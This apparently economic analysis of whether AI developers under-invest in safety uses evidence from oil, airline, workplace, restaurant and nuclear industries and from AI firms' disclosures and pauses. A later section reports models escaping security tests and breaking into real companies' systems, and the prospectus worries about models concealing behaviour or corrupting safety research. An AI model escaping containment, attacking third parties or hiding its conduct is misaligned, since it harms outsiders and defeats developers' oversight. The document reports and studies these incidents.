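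A government would have more reason to rescue a developer if hospitals and payment systems depended on its models than if its customers could switch quickly. But it might rescue only the services, by keeping the models running under a new owner, which would give lenders less reason to expect repayment. The prospect of a rescue has little effect on borrowing costs for a company that raises most of its money by selling shares. It matters more for companies that borrow to build the computing capacity that developers rely on.

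### The most optimistic developer acts first

Even if every firm bore all the harm it caused, the firm that took a risky project would tend to be the one that most underestimated the danger. In the example with a prize of 10, a firm gains by switching to the risky project only if the chance of success is above about 55%. If the true chance is 50%, a firm that estimates it correctly will keep the safe project, but one that believes it is 60% will switch, and society will get 8.5 on average instead of 10.

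The problem grows with the number of firms that could act alone. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and going ahead with it, and their mistakes are independent. With five firms, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if firms aren't optimistic on average, as long as they disagree and any one of them can act.

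A developer could guard against this by asking why nobody else has acted. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each developer judges it correctly 80% of the time. A developer that judges the project good should at first put the chance that it is good at 80%. If it then learns that four others independently judged the project harmful, it should lower that chance to about 1.5%. In practice, it may not know whether its rivals examined the project at all, or whether they rejected it because it was dangerous or expensive.

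Developers also read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes are probably correlated. This makes it less likely that one of them will be far more optimistic than the rest, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. The same selection helps when a project is good, because five developers are much less likely than one to overlook it. Whether society benefits on balance depends on how much harm a bad project does before anyone can stop it. If the developer can withdraw the product, the harm may be tolerable and other firms may learn from the mistake.

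One developer's optimism can lead its competitors to take more risk. When firms race only because they fear missing out, a single developer that thinks its product is safe can cause a more cautious rival to release a product it would rather have tested first.

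## Evidence from other industries

Economists have tested several of these arguments in industries that have recorded accidents for decades. The best studies compare firms whose incentives changed because of a law or sudden event with firms whose incentives did not. Most of these studies show only whether firms respond to an incentive, not whether they invest too little in safety.

### Oil producers that could walk away

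A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this in Texas, where many oil and gas producers are tiny. In the study's data for the six years to February 2002, three-fifths of the state's 8,235 producers had annual revenue below about $251,000. When a well stops producing, its owner must plug it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging usually costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small producer could avoid this cost by going out of business and leaving the state with an "orphan" well.

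In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to post a bond, a form of insurance against failing to pay for damage. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price according to the producer's finances and safety record. Each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare output between producers that already had bonds and similar producers that did not need them yet.

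The table shows what changed. The last two rows set the earlier rate at 100.

| Outcome in Texas | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of producers leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells orphaned per month | about 16 | about 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | 100 | 75 |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per drilling rig | 100 | 31 |

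Much of the improvement seems to come from a change in who ran the wells. The smallest three-fifths of producers transferred 3.9% of their best leases to other operators in a normal year, but 12.8% in the year the rule took effect. Small producers also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Large producers, which already had assets to lose, committed about as many violations as before.

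The fall in blowouts is the least certain of these results, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. A before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 66% to 69%. The estimate drops to 51% after adjusting for wider trends using Louisiana, which had no new rule. Louisiana is an imperfect comparison because it has a different mix of large and small firms.

Even with the bonds, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, 2026). One reason may be that companies sell old wells to firms with little to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells were especially likely to go to low-earning firms. After a sale, the wells produced about as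 much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them.

Both sides can gain from such a sale. Suppose a well will earn another $50,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. A large company loses $50,000 by keeping it. A small company with $20,000 in assets could take over the well, pay the $50,000 to its owners and go bankrupt before plugging it. The owners would lose the $20,000 but still end up $30,000 better off. The large company could even pay the small one to take the well. Some of the difference in plugging may instead arise because owners choose to sell the wells that are hardest to plug. Even so, AI liability rules could create the same problem if they held only a product's current operator liable, because a rich developer could then sell a risky product to a poor company.

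### Airlines and factories short of money

A firm that expects to pay for every accident may still skimp on safety when it is short of cash, because safety work costs money now and pays off later. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) looked for this effect in 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

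The margin of error on this estimate just includes zero, but the link is stronger and clearer when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because well-run airlines are both more profitable and safer.

The effect seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines. For them, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to establish that the two groups differed, so Rose also examined reports of dangerous incidents that did not result in an accident. Among small airlines, each extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. The largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but this may be because they were more willing to report them. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may differ because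 they face closer inspection or can raise money more easily.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's later analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below recent levels. They were least safe when they were close to their profit targets, perhaps because a small saving on safety could then decide whether they met them. This suggests that regulators should watch not only struggling airlines, as Rose's result implies, but also airlines that are narrowly missing or meeting their targets.

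Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, injuries at its workplaces rose by about 5.6% the following year. Debt might be a sign of something else, such as bad management, so they also examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

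- In 2004 the United States briefly let companies bring home foreign profits at a low tax rate.
- In the financial crisis, some companies happened to have large debts falling due when lenders stopped lending.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

In each case, companies with more cash had fewer injuries. The estimates imply that a large rise in cash flow (one standard deviation) would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. Each event is weak evidence by itself. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the financial crisis, and the third comparison included only 19 oil companies. The tax estimate became less certain in one of the two statistical models when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry. Still, a single alternative explanation would have to account for the results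 of all three events.

Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. If that is right, companies short of cash may cut safety work that would have paid for itself. Heavier liability might not fix this, and a large payment to victims could leave a company with even less to spend on safety.

Cohn and Wardlaw report that Filer and Golbe, by contrast, found fewer violations of safety rules at companies with more debt. They argue that Filer and Golbe's sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

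Lenders can prevent the gambles described earlier, but they can also make safety worse. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety deteriorates when lenders intervene after a company breaks its loan conditions, because they press the company to cut costs. A lender that stops an AI developer from betting everything on an untested design might also cause the developer to lay off some testers.

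### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In response, the county began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene in January 1998, and many restaurants had to display their grades in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. If buyers' ignorance discourages firms from improving quality, the grades should have made restaurants cleaner.

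*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants improved their hygiene when they had to display hygiene grades. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and scores rose by about 5%. Some of the rise probably came from lenient inspectors, since a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest mark that earned an A. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that nearly always come from food, and estimated that compulsory display of the grades reduced them by 20%.

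Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the 20% estimate in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They concluded that the evidence does not support the estimate. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Ho and colleagues used hospital records going back to 1983, which showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began and that admissions then fell sharply across the region.

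Suppose the end of the outbreak cut admissions by 25% in Los Angeles and neighbouring counties, but by only 5% in northern California. The change in grading would seem to have prevented about a fifth of cases in Los Angeles if the county were compared with the north, but none if it were compared with its neighbours. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. They also found that correcting the statistical model reduced the estimated effect in Los Angeles to roughly zero.

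In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but they accept that the fall is statistically insignificant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. This does not prove that the grades failed to prevent illness. An earlier version of the critique, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, reports that better research designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions.

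Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study in San Francisco, supports it. It reports that publishing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another. Buyers may therefore respond to a safety rating if it appears where they choose a model, even if they would ignore it on a developer's website.

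Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County can also be used to test the argument that firms will disclose their quality voluntarily. Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display their grades, and scores there rose almost as much as in cities where display was compulsory. That fits Grossman's theory that customers will assume the worst about a firm that doesn't disclose its quality. But restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. They also had an official grade in a standard format, whereas AI developers usually choose what to publish and how to present it.

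Reputation also improved restaurant hygiene before grades were introduced. Jin and Leslie report in *Choices* that chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than independent ones. A customer who falls ill at one branch may avoid the others, so a chain has more to lose. Polinsky and Shavell expected reputation to have the same effect on large firms with many product lines.

### Garages, laboratories and power stations

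The clearest evidence that competition can reduce safety comes from a market in which customers want the firm to ignore a problem. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied garages in New York State that test cars for excessive pollution. A driver whose car fails may have to pay for repairs, while the pollution from a car that wrongly passes harms everyone nearby. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed.

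The study compares garages in different places, and those with more competitors might have tested cleaner cars or differed in other ways. Bennett and colleagues could adjust for the age and type of car, but they could not see whether a particular pass was honest. Leniency is a plausible explanation because garages lose customers after failing their cars, which gives them a reason to cheat. If AI developers can choose among several evaluators, they may likewise favour the most lenient one.

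In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found evidence of rushed work among biologists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and a public database contains objective measures of each structure's accuracy. Hill and Stein used information available before the work began to predict how important each structure would be. Structures predicted to be more important attracted more competing teams, took less time to complete and were less accurate.

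To check whether important proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein examined scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's importance and poor-quality structures was weaker, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the problem. The pressure to publish first resembles the pressure to release an AI model before testing is complete. But an inaccurate structure rarely injures anyone, and other scientists can improve it later, so the biologists had less reason to slow down than a developer whose mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

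Nuclear power shows that stronger commercial incentives need not reduce safety. When some American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold many reactors to companies that earned market prices for their power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that regulated utilities kept. Output rose at the sold reactors, and safety did not deteriorate and on some measures improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase output.

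A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Maintenance that prevents accidents also prevents shutdowns, so an owner that keeps the extra revenue has more reason to do it. Regulators also inspected reactors closely under both kinds of owner. The study's main weakness is that Hausman had to rely on minor events, such as unplanned shutdowns and fires. A reactor could have few of these events while its chance of a very rare disaster increased.

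Similarly, Rose found no rise in airline accident risk after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Accident rates fell over the whole period as technology improved, and federal safety rules remained in force. Accidents might have fallen faster without deregulation, but there is no sign of the surge we would expect if competition simply led airlines to cut costs at the expense of safety.

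Reactor owners and airlines lose business when something goes wrong, but a garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test gains a satisfied customer. If AI follows the same pattern, competition should do the least damage to the reliability of AI agents that businesses depend on, and the most to safeguards against misuse, which protect people who never chose the product.

### When liability encourages invention

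Opponents of heavy liability argue that it discourages useful inventions. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturing firms facing different liability costs. Firms with moderate costs did more research on their products than firms with low costs, perhaps because safer designs reduced the claims against them. At very high costs the relationship reversed, and firms did less research. However, the comparison is partly between industries, and an industry with many lawsuits may differ from others in how much there is to invent.

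Galasso and Luo studied the question in medicine, where changes in the law and in the courts allow a better comparison. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) examines American states that limited how much doctors and hospitals had to pay injured patients. Inventors then patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where patients often sued. This is probably because doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make treatment safer, so lower liability can reduce demand for inventions that prevent harm. Patents are an imperfect measure of this effect because they don't show how many patients benefit.

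Their second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect. Vitek made jaw implants that failed and injured patients. It went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied one of the materials. Suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and invention in implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Invention in the materials did not change noticeably.

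An invented example shows why a supplier might leave such a market. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year from implant makers and faces a 1% annual chance of lawsuits costing $50 million. The lawsuits would cost it an average of $500,000 a year, so it will stop selling unless it can raise its prices or get the implant makers to cover the risk. A small implant maker cannot credibly promise to pay $50 million. This is a problem for the proposal to make rich companies liable for harm caused by poorer companies that use their products.

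DuPont's exit from the implant market also limits a result from Tsoy's model of AI suppliers, in which moving liability to the supplier only raises its fees. DuPont could easily leave because its other customers were worth far more to it than implant makers were. An AI developer might likewise stop serving small medical start-ups if their patients could sue it for any mistake. It would be more likely to stay if it were liable only for defects in its own model, because it could reduce that risk by improving the model.

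### How closely these industries resemble AI

The table compares several of these industries by how often harm occurs, who suffers it and whether victims can identify the firm at fault.

| Industry | How often harm occurs | Who suffers most | Can victims trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas wells | Often, sometimes over many years | Neighbours and the state | Usually, but the owner may be bankrupt |
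| Airlines | About three accidents per million departures | Passengers and crew | Usually |
| Workplaces | About four injuries per 100 workers a year | Employees | Usually |
| Restaurants | Often, but few cases reach hospital | Customers | Rarely |
| Vehicle testing | Every time a dirty car wrongly passes | The public | Almost never |
| Medical implants | Sometimes years after surgery | Patients | Usually |

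AI can cause harm of nearly every kind in the table. An AI agent that handles a company's invoices may make frequent errors, and the company usually knows who supplied it. Workplace injuries are a fair comparison, including the finding that firms take less care when money is short. Fraud with a cloned voice is more like vehicle testing, because the person using the product is satisfied and the victim cannot trace the harm to its source. A payment network shutdown caused by an AI system would be as rare and visible as an air crash, but it would harm many people who had never bought anything from the developer.

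When accidents are rare, it is hard to tell whether a policy reduces them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in accidents, a study needs roughly 350 accidents before the policy and 280 after it, even if accidents happen independently and nothing else changes. Rose studied about 980 airline accidents over 30 years but could not show that small airlines responded differently from large ones. A study of AI could rarely follow a single model for close to 30 years.

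AI accidents may also come in clusters, since one flaw can affect every customer of a popular model. Los Angeles recorded 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness, but most came from outbreaks, so they provided much less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would have. If a new safety rule came into force shortly after a cluster of AI failures, accidents would probably fall whether or not the rule had any effect.

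The Texas producers that changed their behaviour most had revenues of thousands of dollars, while the largest AI developers earn billions. Boomhower's result is therefore better evidence about start-ups that build risky products on someone else's model than about the largest developers. Those developers may be more like the large drillers and airlines in these studies, whose safety changed little when insurance rules or profits changed.

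## What AI firms have done

The largest AI developers publish far less about safety than airlines and oil regulators do, so most evidence about them consists of individual decisions. Critics cite weakened promises and accidents, while defenders cite delayed models. Disliking either kind of decision does not make it evidence of under-investment.

### What the companies disclose

In September 2026 Anthropic published one of the few direct figures on safety work. It estimated that such work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work, used about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers such figures as a way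 for the public to follow its progress, and expects them to change if developers agree to slow down.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for running models for customers. If a third of the total went on research and development, 6% of research computing would be about $200 million a quarter. If two-thirds did, it would be about $400 million. Neither amount includes salaries.

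The share of computing power used for safety may also be a poor guide to the share of effort. If a company has 200 safety researchers and 800 others, and each of the others uses four times as much computing power, safety has 20% of the researchers but only 6% of the computing power. Both shares also depend on what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

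Anthropic's figure covers one week, which ended the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. A second estimate would show whether Anthropic changed its priorities after the disclosure.

OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, and the company says it will not pass the extra cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Suppose a training run costs $100 million, so monitoring adds $20 million. If an accident would cost society $500 million, monitoring is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by more than four percentage points. A firm that bears only $100 million of the loss would want a reduction of more than 20 points. OpenAI chose to pay, so it either expected a large fall in risk or stood to lose more than this firm does.

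No comparable public figures exist across the leading developers for safety staff, total safety spending or days of testing before release. Counting published safety papers would not be a reliable substitute, because it would understate the work of a company that kept its best techniques secret and overstate the work of one that split its research into many small papers.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work by purpose and publish the totals. Their aim is to verify a slowdown, such as a company cutting capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%. They think audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the totals would be accurate enough to detect such a large cut, but not to distinguish a company that devotes 6% of its computing to safety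 from one that devotes none.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to warn investors about the main risks to their money. Anthropic's warnings took up about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Anthropic told investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with rivals and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said it had delayed training a new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. EconoTimes does not report a safety budget. Accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much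 of that goes to making models safer and how much to making them more capable.

Anthropic also described how its own models could cause trouble. Nolan reports that the models write a growing share of the company's code and do more of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at concealing what they do, which may make their behaviour harder to measure. ABC News quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

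Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for writing so much about risks to investors and so little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. In the basic model, a prospectus lists the parts of L, the loss that falls on the firm. A harm that Anthropic would never pay for belongs there only if it could also damage the company's reputation or bring new regulation. Readers therefore can't learn from the prospectus how far D exceeds L, however long it is, though the omission of such harm doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores it.

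Mowshowitz instead criticizes Anthropic for playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. On this reading, investors learn that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does. They also learn that it plans to use AI to build better AI, the self-improvement advantage described earlier, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

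A month later, though not in reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Neither puts a dollar figure on the sacrifices. Even with that figure, we would still need to know how much harm each sacrifice prevented.

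### Whether safety attracts customers and staff

If safety brings in business, Anthropic may have made some of these sacrifices for profit. Fortune titled one section of a profile of the company "Safety leads to sales". In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes calls safety central to the company's brand. Neither article shows how many customers chose Anthropic because its models were safer and how many because the models wrote better code.

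Amodei's own evidence is mostly about recruitment. When a responsible practice draws new employees to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and reports that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and says customers sometimes have a similar influence. A developer will adopt a practice that saves it money on hiring even if customers never notice.

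Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how important the practice is. Candidates, like customers, also see only some of what a company does, so they mainly reward visible safety work.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that restraint can also cost a firm sales. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.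 The company warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic will turn down a project even when refusing hurts the company, but much weaker evidence about the gap between private and social interests. The government and the company disagree about whether the forbidden uses would do more good than harm, and a larger safety budget would not settle that disagreement.

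### Who decides how much Anthropic spends

Ordinary shareholders will have little say in these choices. Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

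| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with legal exceptions |
| F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

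Classes F, T and E carry no right to profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

The founders can therefore spend more on safety than outside shareholders would like, though the voting rules do not require it. Their votes would also protect a founder who underestimated a risk. The voting structure weakens the pressure on Anthropic to maximise profit, so the simple model of the firm fits Anthropic less well than it fits a company whose shareholders can replace the board. The structure does not change what customers will pay for or how quickly rivals catch up.

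### Promises that companies weakened

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, even if nobody else paused. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the change as a reason.

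The race model gives Anthropic a possible defence. In the earlier example where an early firm keeps 70% of the market, a firm that waits alone loses profit without making society safer, because its rival serves all the customers and causes all the expected harm. A promise to wait if others do would be worth more than a promise to wait alone.

The defence holds only if the rival is just as dangerous and can serve everyone. It is weak if the firm that pauses has the most capable model, because its rivals could not immediately offer criminals or customers an equally capable one. The defence also leaves out how a promise to pause affects other firms. If rivals believe the promise, it can prevent a race when the first-mover advantage is small. Anthropic can still pause after removing its promise, but its rivals have less reason to expect that it will.

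OpenAI missed a more specific target. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune magazine reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Such announcements are therefore an unreliable guide to spending. A fifth may not have been the right amount, because the company chose a round number before it knew what the team would find.

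The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to evaluate models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made the process more efficient.

Both accounts could be true, and the number of days can't show whether the tests are too short. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. If a test lasting months catches 80% of such flaws and one lasting a week catches 75%, the longer test prevents $2.5 million more in expected harm. Customers might easily lose more than that by waiting. If the short test catches only 40%, the difference is $20 million. A developer could help resolve the dispute by running both tests on some of its models and publishing what the short one missed.

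### Models that entered other companies' systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already told the police, without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Booth reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

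OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face incident as the most severe event of its kind that the company has found. An unreleased research model was the main cause. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security failure, and later concluded that its models had used unintended methods to solve hard tasks.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed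 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These are clear cases of harm to outsiders, who had not agreed to take part in any test. Each company could learn who was responsible once the developer came forward, which makes compensation easier than it is for a victim of voice fraud, who cannot learn this.

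An accident can look cheap to prevent in hindsight even if the developer did not under-invest in safety. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year and could spend $500 on each to check that it is isolated from the internet, for a total of $5 million. If the checks would prevent four incidents that cost $1 million each, they would cost more than they save. If each incident costs $2 million, the checks would save $8 million and the developer should make them. The public accounts are most useful for understanding what caused the incidents. To study under-investment, researchers would also need to know the losses and the number of tests that went well.

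OpenAI's response is more informative than the accident. Within about a month, it was paying for monitoring that it could presumably have introduced earlier. Perhaps it had spent too little because other people would bear the damage, or because it had underestimated the danger. Its change of mind about the cause supports the second explanation, at least in part. But in analyzing the incident, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests. A company that monitors its tests less closely will learn less about how its models behave in them, so weak incentives could have caused some of OpenAI's ignorance of the danger.

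Similar accidents at four developers suggest a shared problem rather than one careless team. The developers may all have used similar methods and made the same mistake. This could weaken the legal response, because courts often consider industry practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care, though they can find a whole industry careless.

### Did the accidents make safety more profitable?

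Some people argue that the Hugging Face incident increased the commercial demand for safety. Customers and managers could previously regard an AI model attacking a real company as a remote possibility, but after the incident a developer had to expect that another attack would drive away customers, bring in regulators and interrupt its work. Rolfes says an accident could hurt Anthropic's investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. All of these increase L.

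In the earlier spending example, doubling the firm's loss from $100 million to $200 million raises its safety spending from $6.9 million to $13.9 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. The best amount for society is still $23.0 million, so greater demand only narrows the gap.

The argument also implies that when charities and governments pay for safety research, firms can cut their own spending. If an outside funder gives the firm that wants to spend $6.9 million another $5 million worth of the same kind of safety work, the firm can cut its own spending to $1.9 million and the chance of an accident stays at 10%. Outside money does more good when it pays for work that no developer would fund, such as basic research that rivals can copy.

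Safety work that prevents visible accidents may reduce the pressure to do more of it. After several years without one, customers may stop asking about safety and managers may conclude that they can spend less on it. If visible accidents are what persuade companies to be careful, safety spending will tend to rise after a year with accidents and fall after several years without them, even if the underlying danger keeps growing.

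There is good evidence that developers changed their behaviour after July 2026, but much less that customers did. OpenAI and Anthropic brought in outside evaluators, and OpenAI paid for monitoring. They may have acted because they expected new laws or because their own staff were alarmed. Sales figures for products that differ mainly in safety would help to tell these explanations apart, but no developer has published any.

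### Decisions to hold back

OpenAI slowed its work twice in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow work on it, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

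Voss reports that the slowdown cut off some business customers in the middle of their tasks, without warning. OpenAI's rivals gained a little time, and Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down as well. Astra's delay was short. By late October, Mowshowitz was citing the model as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

The pause came after an accident and an alarming test result, when OpenAI had good commercial reasons to be careful. A second attack might have driven away customers or led the government to intervene. The pause therefore shows that large developers respond to private losses, as the basic model predicts, but not that they respond enough.

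Anthropic's delay looks more voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

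This appears to be the delay Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus. The company's shares still opened 34% above their offer price on 19 November, according to EconoTimes. Investors may have approved of the delay or thought it unimportant, and nobody knows what they would have paid without it.

Self-interest can explain much of the delay. A thief who copied a model's weights would take one of Anthropic's most valuable assets, so the company would want to protect them even if it didn't care about outsiders. The delay may also hurt the company less than Amodei suggests. In the earlier example of a race, two firms still preferred to finish testing when a latecomer needed two months to catch up. Six weeks is shorter, though a lead may matter more in research than in sales.

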